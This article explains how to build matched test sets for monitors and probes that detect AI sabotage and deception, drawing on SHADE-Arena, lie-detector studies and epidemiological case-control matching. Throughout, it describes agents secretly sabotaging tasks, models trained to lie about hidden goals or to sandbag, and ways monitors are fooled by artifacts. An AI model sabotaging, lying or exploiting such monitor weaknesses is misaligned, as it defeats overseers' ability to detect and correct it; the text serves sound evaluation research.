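# Designing matched evaluation sets for AI misbehavior monitors without overmatching

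## What is a monitor test, and why pair the transcripts?

A monitor is a language model, a small classifier or a person that reviews what an AI system has done and scores how suspicious it looks. The system under review is usually an agent, a language model that works through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A transcript is the record of that work, made up of the messages, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. In a monitor test, evaluators run the monitor on transcripts whose contents they already know. Some contain deception or sabotage (the misbehaving transcripts) and the rest don't (the benign ones). A good monitor gives the misbehaving ones higher scores.

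### Monitors in use

Most monitors are language models with a prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one frontier AI typically reviews the actions and reasoning of another. What the monitor sees varies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes tests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) where the monitor receives the agent's main task, the transcript, and an instruction to look for misbehavior, but not the prompt that told the agent to do a side task.

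A probe works on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) monitor agents with probes by adding a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "Yes", then "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores. This takes far less compute than having a second large model read everything.

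People can also review transcripts, but they are slow. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts, has 1,014 runs that reviewers checked by hand and found benign, and another 8,229 that METR presumes are benign but nobody checked.

Monitoring is meant to catch trouble early enough to act. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor's alarm can set off an automatic safeguard or a human review. Companies also use several monitors in sequence. The internal system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, passes cases up through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main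 oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies. It therefore matters whether the tests of these monitors measure the right thing.

### Thresholds, rates and AUROC

To turn a monitor's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor flags a transcript. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign transcripts that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a "miss rate", which is one minus the true-positive rate, and a "false alarm rate", which is the same as the false-positive rate.

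The share of sabotage a monitor catches and the share of benign transcripts it flags mean little without each other. In *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, Kucukkurt and Elasky (2026) ran six language models as monitors over 550 sabotage transcripts and 550 benign ones. GPT 5.6 Luna caught 92.5% of the sabotage and Kimi K3 caught 85.8%, but Luna also flagged 31.5% of the benign transcripts, compared with 2.4% for Kimi K3. Anyone who had to investigate the alarms would probably choose Kimi K3.

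Lowering the threshold catches more sabotage but raises more false alarms, so comparing monitors at one threshold may only show that one flags transcripts more readily than another. The usual solution is to compare their AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 1 if every misbehaving transcript outscores every benign one, 0.5 for random guessing, and 0 if every benign transcript outscores every misbehaving one.

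Take a test with six transcripts. The misbehaving ones score 9, 6 and 4, and the benign ones score 7, 3 and 2. That gives nine comparisons. The 9 beats all three benign scores. The 6 beats the 3 and the 2 but loses to the 7, and so does the 4. Seven of the nine comparisons come out right, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. In general, with *m* misbehaving scores $s_i$ and *n* benign scores $t_j$, and counting a tie as half,

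$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=t_j]\right).$$

The name comes from a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold drops from 10. At a threshold of 8, the monitor catches one of the three misbehaving transcripts with no false alarms. At 7, it raises one false alarm. By 4, it has caught all three misbehaving transcripts with no further false alarms. The area under this stepped curve is again 7/9.

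The AUROC does not show where on the staircase the monitor will operate. Real monitors read many benign transcripts, so only the far left of the graph, where false alarms are rare, is of much use. In the toy example, an evaluator who tolerates no false alarms catches one saboteur in three, whatever the AUROC. The same problem occurs at full scale. A probe for false statements in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the misbehaving transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

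Monitors with similar AUROCs can also perform very differently at low false-positive rates. Much of the work in the field uses SHADE-Arena, a set of environments in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The best monitor that Kutasov and colleagues tested in *SHADE-Arena* (2025) reached an AUROC of 0.87. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues had reached 0.987 with their best probe and 0.977 with the strongest language-model monitor that saw only the agent's actions. (These aren't quite comparable with the 2025 figure, since the later team scored single steps from different agents.) The two later scores differ by only 0.01, but at a 1% false-positive rate, on one of the three agents, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than the Kimi K3 monitor did.

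### Where the two halves come from

All of these numbers depend on the benign transcripts as much as on the misbehaving ones, and evaluators have to collect or create both. Before a system is deployed there are no real cases of harm to collect, as the AI Security Institute points out in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), so developers fabricate them. Natural cases remain scarce afterwards. METR's collection has 103 unprompted examples of agents trying to get round the constraints of a task, compared with 1,505 runs that METR produced by prompting agents to underperform, refuse or sabotage, or by editing transcripts afterwards.

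Staging the misbehavior can easily introduce unintended differences between the two halves of the test set. Suppose an evaluator takes every sabotage transcript from server administration, where sabotage is easy to set up, and every benign one from essay writing. A monitor that gives 10 to any transcript mentioning a server and 0 to everything else would then have an AUROC of 1, even though it can't detect sabotage. If a company used this monitor on agents that look after servers, it would flag every one of them.

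Milder versions of this flaw occur in real research. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected true answers from models under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The false answers could therefore be identified from the system prompt alone. The team then placed both answers to each question under the character's prompt and retested eight earlier probes. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than guessing.

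The shared prompt can't explain all of that drop. Under the flat-earther's prompt, a true answer also disobeys the instruction and is less likely to be written by the model, and von Klinski and colleagues suspect that the probes were tracking those differences too. Still, one of the two probes that hardly moved (0.906 to 0.901) had been trained on examples in which the true and false answers shared a system prompt, which suggests that the shared prompt contributed to the drop.

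### Ways to pair

The remedy is to make the misbehaving and benign halves of the test set alike in every feature that shouldn't reveal which transcripts contain misbehavior. A matched pair is a misbehaving transcript and a benign one that share stated features, such as the task, the model and the format. Evaluators make these pairs in several ways, and each leaves something different uncontrolled.

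The most common way to pair transcripts from agents is to run the same task twice, once with a secret side task added and once with the main task only. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this on SHADE-Arena, and *How does information access affect LLM monitors* describes the same design. It keeps the main task, the tools and usually the model the same, but the instructions differ, and these can leave traces even when the monitor never sees them. Kucukkurt and Elasky used transcripts from an attacking agent that had detailed human guidance on how to attack, while their honest agent had no coaching.

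Evaluators can remove that difference by giving the model the same prompt repeatedly until it has behaved both ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues took exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, added a hint pointing to a different answer, and sampled each hinted question up to 16 times. Sometimes the model followed the hint, contradicting the belief its earlier answers had shown, and sometimes it kept its original answer. One response of each kind to the same question makes a pair with identical instructions. Yang and colleagues label some of their 1,505 pairs in a similar way, by whether a model follows or resists a misleading cue. This method keeps only the questions on which the model behaves both ways, which left between 197 and 601 questions for each of the nine models in *Telling FIBS*.

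A minimal edit matches transcripts even more tightly, by taking one transcript and changing as little as possible. Many of the training examples in *Telling FIBS* are chats that end with the user asking something like "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers write in "Yes" for one copy and "No" for the other, and everything before that last word is the same. They do this for chats with a truthful first answer and for chats with a deceptive one, so "Yes" is a lie in some examples and the truth in others. The drawback is that the model never chose the word it appears to have said. DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, is matched more loosely. Language models wrote one truthful and one deceptive reply to each prompt, so the whole reply can differ.

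Frequency matching balances whole groups without pairing individual transcripts. Kucukkurt and Elasky generated their benign transcripts with the same model and on the same 116 tasks as the attacks, with equal numbers of benign and attack runs for each task. A monitor therefore can't predict the label from the task alone. The same approach can balance other features, but balancing them one at a time may leave combinations unbalanced. For example, long transcripts could still be mostly sabotage on one task and mostly benign on another.

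True partners also allow a narrower measurement. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a paired version of the AUROC, the chance that a deceptive answer scores above the truthful answer from the same example. If the six toy transcripts above were paired as 9 and 7, 6 and 3, and 4 and 2, this within-pair AUROC would be 1, while the ordinary, pooled AUROC would still be 0.78.

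### What a pair should share

Making the paired transcripts more alike improves the test only up to a point, because misbehavior itself makes transcripts different. Kucukkurt and Elasky's set includes an example of each kind of difference that an evaluator has to tell apart.

- A **context feature** is fixed before the agent does anything, like the task or the model. Both halves of their set come from Claude Opus 4.5 working on the same tasks.
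- An **artifact** is a difference that comes from how the evaluators made the set and would be absent in deployment. When the agents called the command line, the attack transcripts labeled the command "cmd" and the benign ones labeled it "command", every single time, over more than 22,000 calls. The two labels do exactly the same thing. A search for one word would have separated the classes perfectly, so Kucukkurt and Elasky edited the benign transcripts to use "cmd".
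- A **consequence feature** is a difference that the misbehavior causes, and a monitor may properly use it. The attacks ran to 27.8 steps on average and the benign runs to 24.4, perhaps because the attacking agent had two jobs to do. If that is the reason, a real saboteur would leave the same trace, and Kucukkurt and Elasky left the difference in.

Length is harder to sort this way. The attacks had more steps but fewer characters, partly because an earlier round of editing had removed redundant checks from them. So the higher step count looks like a consequence of sabotage, while the lower character count is at least partly an artifact of editing. Evaluators can't ignore length, either. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that beyond 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), standard monitors gave benign transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious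 ones.

With too little matching, a monitor gets credit for recognizing servers or the word "cmd". Too much matching removes the evidence a monitor should use, a problem that epidemiologists, who met it in studies of disease, call overmatching. Suppose the sabotage consists of copying a customer database, and an evaluator keeps only benign transcripts in which the agent also opened that database and sent a large file somewhere. Each requirement makes the pairs look fairer but removes a difference that a competent monitor would have noticed. If the evaluator kept adding requirements until the transcripts in each pair were identical, no monitor could do better than 0.5.

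## How do artifacts inflate measured detection?

An artifact raises a monitor's score according to how unevenly it falls on the two halves of the test. Suppose a crude monitor gives 1 to every transcript that contains some marker, such as the word "cmd", and 0 to the rest. A share *p* of the misbehaving transcripts and a share *q* of the benign ones contain the marker. The monitor wins a comparison when only the misbehaving transcript has the marker, and ties when both or neither do, so

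$$\text{AUROC}=p(1-q)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{p-q}{2}.$$

If an artifact appears in 80% of the misbehaving transcripts and 10% of the benign ones, a monitor that checks only for that artifact gets an AUROC of 0.85, even though it can't detect misbehavior. Real monitors combine artifacts like this with genuine evidence of misbehavior, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed.

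Researchers found similar artifacts in datasets for natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written a second sentence for each label, and those who needed a contradiction, for instance, often used words like "nobody" and "never". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of one dataset and 53% of another, when guessing would get about a third. This test became known as the hypothesis-only baseline, because the second sentence is called the hypothesis. The equivalent for monitors is a surface classifier, which evaluators can use to audit a finished set.

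Monitor tests have the same weakness because someone has to produce the misbehavior for the test. Artifacts can come from the instruction to misbehave, from using different models or tool formats for the misbehaving and benign transcripts, from editing only one of the two sets, or from taking the benign transcripts from an easier setting.

### The instruction to lie

Language models don't lie often enough for most experiments, so researchers instruct them to lie. If the instruction stays in the transcript, a monitor can detect the instruction instead of the lie. A probe can do this even when scoring a much later sentence, because the activations at each token carry information from earlier text. Removing the instruction afterwards may not be enough, because a model told to deceive tends to exaggerate the deception.

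One influential kind of deception probe uses the instruction as the training label. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each factual statement appears in two training examples, once after a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe's input omits the statement's last five tokens ("The blue whale is the..."), so the words don't yet show whether the statement will be true or false. The probe learns to predict which prompt preceded the statement.

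Natarajan and colleagues think that such a probe captures the intention to deceive, since the statement's wording can't reveal whether it is deceptive. The original probes also reached AUROCs above 0.96 on quite different tests, including one where a model conceals insider trading. A probe that had learned only to recognize the phrase "deceptive person" shouldn't score that high on those tests.

The probe's success depends heavily on how the test gets the model to lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. With the original prompts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.984 on a game where the model is explicitly told to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on questions where the model lies under pressure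 about facts it knows. Training with prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the last figure to 0.697, though the researchers picked those prompts after seeing the test results. A probe like this does well when the test elicits lies in a way that resembles its training prompts, so an evaluator may not learn much from a high score about lies with other causes.

#### DolusChat with and without the instruction

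*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* measures more directly what the instruction contributes. Each DolusChat prompt gives the model an awkward fact, such as a data breach, and a question from a user. The team collected answers to these prompts from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. To get lies, they usually added one of four instructions, such as "Please be deceptive in your response", but sometimes the models lied without one. A language-model judge labeled the answers, and the team kept only the prompts that had produced both a truthful and a deceptive one. Each pair is therefore two answers by the same model to the same prompt.

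The team very probably removed the instruction before collecting activations for the detector, a linear probe. They don't say so outright, but they showed the instruction to the model only during generation, gave the judge the original prompt, and describe each finished example as one system prompt with two answers.

The within-pair AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies. On unprompted lies, detectors trained on the models' own answers scored 0.61 for the 8B model and 0.72 for the 70B model, while those trained on DolusChat's ready-made answers scored 0.54 and 0.53, hardly better than guessing. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the 8B model's unprompted lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

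The overall scores looked excellent, at 0.94 and 0.98, because few of the lies were unprompted: 271 of 2,979 for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70B. When both kinds of lie face the same truthful answers, the pooled AUROC is the average of the two kinds' AUROCs, weighted by their numbers. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed on the others would score

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{122}{2928}\approx 0.98$$

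on the 70B set, which is what the real detector scored. (The team also says that 27–29% of the deceptive answers came without an instruction, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The within-pair figures don't depend on that share.)

Even without the instruction, the detector may have relied partly on signs of bad acting. In the six example pairs the researchers print, three of the deceptive answers contain stage directions, such as "laughs nervously" and "leans in, lowering voice", and none of the truthful ones do. A real deceiver would have no reason to include these. The deceptive answers were also shorter, averaging 242 tokens for the 70B model against 291 for the truthful ones.

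The researchers' other explanation is that the unprompted lies are subtler. They mislead by omission, euphemism or invented detail, and some barely mislead at all. In one pair, a religious leader asks a logistics system how safe the donation shipments are, after an audit found that explosives had passed through undetected. Both answers praise the system and then disclose the explosives in nearly the same words. The judge labeled one truthful and the other deceptive, but the detector gave both 0.09, which seems reasonable given how similar they are.

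Some labels may also be wrong. A judge using a larger model agreed with a human on 86% of 50 DolusChat answers, but errors are probably concentrated in the unprompted group, because a model with no instruction to lie mostly tells the truth, which gives the judge more chances to mistake a truthful answer for a lie. In a separate check on 200 uninstructed answers from the 8B model, two versions of the judge's prompt disagreed on 27 answers. A human reviewer found 9 of those deceptive, 7 ambiguous and 11 truthful.

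Mislabeling alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose that genuine unprompted lies are as easy to detect as instructed ones, and that a truthful answer wrongly labeled as a lie scores higher than its partner half the time. Wrong labels would then have to make up about three quarters of the 8B model's unprompted lies to bring the AUROC down to 0.61, and about half of the 70B model's to bring it down to 0.72. For the detectors trained on ready-made answers, the share would have to exceed 90%. The most likely explanation is a mixture of overacting in the instructed lies, subtler unprompted lies and some wrong labels. The detectors' training probably matters too, since the models' own lies used for training were mostly instructed. Under any of these explanations, the AUROC of 0.98 would have misled an evaluator who cares about unprompted lies.

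#### When spontaneous lies are easy to detect

Unprompted lies aren't always this hard for probes. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared unprompted and instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B. The system prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive in the instructed set, and gave it a reason to lie in the spontaneous set. In one spontaneous prompt, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines.

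A probe trained and tested on instructed answers scored a perfect 1.000. However, the instruction appears to have stayed in the context when the probe read the activations, and Luikham also used it as the label, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have earned the same score. On the spontaneous set, the best probe trained on instructed answers had an AUROC of 0.918, while one trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.981. The gap was much wider when the probes also had to tell invention from omission. The probe trained on instructed answers recognized 16% of the spontaneous inventions and 39% of the omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for the probe trained on spontaneous lies.

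Luikham's data also allow a check on the 0.981. Just before the answer began, a probe separated future lies from future honest answers with an AUROC of only 0.604. The scenarios therefore contained little information about whether the answer would be a lie, and most of the signal must have come from the answers.

Selection probably helped make these spontaneous lies much easier to detect than DolusChat's. Luikham's judge rated each answer for each type of deception, and Luikham dropped answers that mixed the types equally, which would tend to leave clearer cases. The best probe had also been trained on spontaneous lies. Transfer from spontaneous to instructed lies was almost perfect, with a score of 0.999, so instructed lies contain the evidence a probe needs to detect spontaneous ones. But a probe trained only on instructed lies can score perfectly on them without learning to use that evidence.

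#### Lies that come from training

Another way to remove the instruction is to train the model to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, wrote system prompts describing a hidden behavior, such as secretly underperforming at mathematics, and collected answers generated with those prompts. They then deleted the prompts and trained models on the answers. The resulting 13 models deny the behavior without an instruction in the context to do so. Their written reasoning shows that they know the denials are false, so these are lies in the ordinary sense.

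Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse here. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill kind and a detector based on word probabilities both fell to about that level. A new probe that uses a follow-up question to the model scored 0.65. A language model reading the reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

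The instruction can't explain all of this drop, because the subject matter and the models changed too. Better probes have also since recovered much of the lost performance. By October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could tell a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. They trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. The earlier failures therefore show that those detectors' good scores on prompted lies didn't transfer, but they don't show that probes need an instruction to work.

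### False statements without deceit

If every benign transcript in a test contains only true statements, a monitor can do well by flagging anything false. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes for this. One had trained on the paired instructions described above and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The new test contained no deception, so every alarm was a false one. (Whether role-play can itself count as deception is a question about labels.)

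Some prompts asked for a sarcastic completion or invited the model to play "Wrong Answers Only". In the "recital" test, the model played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse and had to repeat the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the answers in each of these tests, and on a further set of "counterfactual" prompts.

Both probes gave lower rates in other tests, flagging fewer than 36% of answers when the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, or spoke as an alien newly arrived on Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of answers and the paired-instruction probe flagged 4%.

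The recital result counts most against the probes. Those answers repeat responses that the original role-play dataset labels as deceptive, and the probes still flag them even though the situation has changed. The topic of deception alone can't explain this, since the translations are also about lies and the probes mostly don't flag them. The lower rate for aliens is only weak reassurance, because there may have been less falsehood to detect. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

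Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to false content, role-play or deception-related text, and can't distinguish lies from scripted lines. They limit that conclusion to the two probes and one model they tested. They averaged probe scores over the whole answer, but the paired-instruction probe had trained on unfinished statements. This mismatch could account for some of that probe's false alarms.

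Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that their probes could detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself, and sometimes fired on honest responses. But a reader who saw only an AUROC above 0.96 could easily have missed how much that score depended on the choice of honest responses.

### A different model, tool or editor in one half

Evaluators may take sabotage from a model that will produce it and benign work from the model they plan to deploy. Any habit particular to one model, such as a common opening phrase, frequent bullet points or a way of laying out tool calls, then distinguishes the sabotage from the benign work. A probe trained on part of such a set can learn the habit directly. A language-model monitor with no training on the set might still score higher because of the habit, for example if it rates clumsier writing as more suspicious and the model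 that produced the sabotage happens to write clumsily.

Detectors can be very sensitive to who wrote a text. People and leading commercial models wrote DolusChat's ready-made answers. In *Scaling Trends*, a detector trained on those answers separated the lies from the truthful answers well. But when the team applied it to the 8B Llama model's own writing, at settings that catch nearly all lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. The team didn't test a set with a different author for each label. Still, if a change of author alone can cause that many false positives, a detector could get almost any score on a set whose lies all come from one model and whose honest answers all come from another.

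Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against artifacts in FIBS. Where they had a model generate its own lies, they also included text that the model hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. They balanced the labels exactly, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each source at 8,000 examples.

Authorship can also reveal the label, even when the text is identical. In one test, two specially trained models each deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is a lie for one model and true for the other, and with the reasoning removed, the two transcripts have the same structure. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which no text monitor could do. Because the transcripts come from different models, the probe could in principle have succeeded by recognizing which model it was reading. That seems unlikely here, because the probe was trained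 on FIBS, where telling those two models apart wouldn't have helped.

Differences in tool format can be as reliable a marker as any other. The "cmd" and "command" labels were one example, and they were easy to make the same. Differences that run through the whole transcript are harder to fix, such as when one tool returns whole files and another returns only the changed lines.

Editing only one half of a matched set leaves traces of the editing. If someone removes repetitive steps from the sabotage transcripts, the sabotage looks unusually efficient. If a language model rewrites the transcripts, they pick up its vocabulary. A cut can also create inconsistencies, such as a later message that refers to a file nobody has opened. Edited text also contains words that the original model was unlikely to choose, and that model's activations may reflect this, which would give a probe another cue.

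### Staged misbehavior against ordinary chat

Staged tests use distinctive vocabulary about audits, secrets, confidential memos and threats of dismissal, while ordinary chat is mostly about recipes, homework and broken spreadsheets. A monitor that responds to signs of high stakes can separate the two regardless of what the model did. Using ordinary chat as the comparison also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in high-stakes tasks where the model behaves well.

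The same problem affects thresholds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would raise an alarm, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the released code for setting the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2%. Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about false alarms outside ordinary chat, as the sarcasm and recital tests show. *AgentDecept* is similarly limited because it measures false-positive rates on neutral turns. If those turns lack the pressure that surrounds the deceptive ones, a probe that responds to pressure would catch the deception and still have a low false-positive rate.

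The clearest demonstration comes from a related problem, detecting malicious requests to a model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) followed earlier researchers in training probes on harmful requests from safety benchmarks and benign requests from general datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was also more than 95% accurate on most dataset combinations.

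The probes then missed most harmful requests from other benchmarks. One probe was 99.4% accurate on requests from the benchmark it was trained on but detected none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, another standard collection. Across all the models, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the requests in the two new harmful sets.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content in requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. They also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions containing trigger words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The probes had learned to recognize trigger words and the phrasing of the benchmarks.

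In a further test, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the benchmarks' phrasing, and the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the phrasing had misled the probes. That's probably right, but the paraphrasing could have introduced an artifact of its own. The benign training data in that test came from Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had largely written, so GPT-4o's paraphrasing may have made the harmless versions resemble that data.

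Near-perfect scores on held-out examples from the same collection are therefore weak evidence. Natarajan and colleagues found the same pattern with deception. When they trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Splitting a dataset this way leaves any artifact in both parts, so the probe can learn it in training and use it in testing.

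The staged test itself is a better source of benign examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues score SHADE-Arena one step at a time. They label steps from the start of the sabotage onward as misbehaving, and label the earlier steps of the same run and every step of the honest runs as benign. A probe reads the agent's own activations, which may carry traces of the instruction to sabotage. If the probe reacts only to that instruction, it will raise false alarms on all the early steps of the sabotage runs.

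Suppose a sabotage run has ten steps, with the sabotage starting at step six, and an honest run also has ten. A monitor that detects only the instruction will flag every step of the sabotage run, including all five misbehaving steps and five of the 15 benign ones. Its AUROC is ½ + (1 − ⅓)/2, or 0.83, by the formula above. If the benign steps came only from the honest run, its AUROC would be 1.

But the misbehaving steps now all come late in the run. A monitor that flags every step after the fifth also gets 0.83, because its only false alarms are in the second half of the honest run. A monitor that requires both the instruction and a late step flags exactly the five misbehaving steps and scores 1, without using any information about what the agent did. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, not SHADE-Arena, so the probes could not have learned that combination from the test's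 own labels, but a probe trained on runs labeled this way could.

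## What does epidemiology teach about matching and overmatching?

Epidemiologists have matched sick people with healthy ones since at least the 1920s to make comparisons fairer, and they found that matching can create errors as well as prevent them. Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018), in *Case–control matching*, write that misconceptions about the effects of matching are still common.

### The case-control study

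The direct way to find out whether something causes a disease is a cohort study, which follows a large group of people for years and counts who falls ill. Cohort studies work poorly for rare diseases. For example, McGeoghegan and Binks, in *Leukaemia and low dose radiation*, followed 61,470 people who had worked at four British nuclear plants. Over an average follow-up of 23 years, 90 of them died of leukemia.

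In a case-control study, researchers find people who have a disease (the cases), choose some people who don't (the controls), and look back at whether each person had the exposure of interest, such as radiation, a drug or tobacco. If the exposure was more common among the cases, it is associated with the disease.

Because the researchers decide how many controls to recruit, the share of participants who are ill reveals nothing about the risk of illness. So they compare odds. If *a* cases had the exposure and *b* did not, the odds of exposure among cases are *a*/*b*. With *c* exposed and *d* unexposed controls, the odds ratio is

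$$\text{OR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{ad}{bc}.$$

If the study randomly samples one in a thousand healthy people, *c* and *d* both shrink a thousandfold and the ratio stays the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. For a rare disease, an odds ratio of 2 means that exposed people have about twice the risk.

### An example with age

Mansournia and colleagues work through an example with numbers from Pearce's *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (2016). The population has 200,000 healthy people and 390 ill ones.

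| Age group | Exposed, ill | Unexposed, ill | Exposed, healthy | Unexposed, healthy | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80 | 10 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 2.00 |
| Older | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 2.00 |
| Everyone | 180 | 210 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.86 |

The exposure doubles the odds of disease in both age groups, but it looks slightly protective in the population as a whole. Older people fall ill more often and have the exposure less often, so the lower risk of the mostly young exposed group hides the harm. Age is a confounder, a variable that influences both the exposure and the disease. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the correct odds ratio is 2.00, and about 0.30% of the population would fall ill if everyone had the exposure, compared with 0.15% if nobody did.

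Now suppose researchers recruit all 390 cases and match each with a healthy person from the same age group. They need 90 younger controls, about 72 of them exposed, and 300 older controls, about 60 of them exposed.

| Age group | Exposed cases | Unexposed cases | Exposed controls | Unexposed controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80 | 10 | 72 | 18 | 2.00 |
| Older | 100 | 200 | 60 | 240 | 2.00 |
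| Everyone | 180 | 210 | 132 | 258 | 1.68 |

The bottom row is still wrong, even though the two groups now have identical ages. It is closer to the correct value than before, and it is on the right side of 1.

### The bias that matching adds

Half of the healthy people in this population have the exposure, but only 34% of the matched controls do. The researchers took 300 older controls to match the 300 older cases, and older people seldom have the exposure. This difference is a selection bias, an error that comes from how people got into the study.

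A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, makes the problem easier to see. Age influences both exposure and disease, so there is a confounding path:

$$\text{exposure}\leftarrow\text{age}\rightarrow\text{disease}$$

Choosing controls by age can't remove this path, because it doesn't change how age affected anyone's exposure or health. It does add a new variable, selection into the study. Selection depends on disease, since every ill person gets in and few healthy people do. It also depends on age, since the researchers pick healthy people whose ages fit the cases. That opens another path:

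$$\text{exposure}\leftarrow\text{age}\rightarrow\text{selection}\leftarrow\text{disease}$$

The data contain only selected people, which creates an association between the factors that determine selection. The figure of 1.68 reflects both the original confounding and this new bias.

If the exposure had no effect, cases and controls matched on age would have been exposed equally often at each age. Their overall exposure rates would then also agree, and the unadjusted odds ratio would correctly be 1. When there is a real effect, the unadjusted ratio from matched data falls between the true value and 1. According to *Case–control matching on confounders revisited* (2023), earlier proofs of this assumed that the matching variable was the only confounder and that each association ran in a consistent direction. Without those assumptions, a researcher can't count on the unadjusted ratio to understate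 the effect rather than exaggerate it.

The remedy is to compare like with like in the analysis as well as in the recruitment. A common method, the Mantel–Haenszel estimate, combines the age groups without mixing them. With $n_i$ people in group *i*,

$$\text{OR}_{\text{MH}}=\frac{\sum_i a_i d_i/n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i/n_i}=\frac{8+40}{4+20}=2.$$

The groups also have to be narrow enough. Mansournia and colleagues warn that cancer risk can change considerably within a five-year age band, so a study that matches on such bands and adjusts only for them may still have some confounding by age.

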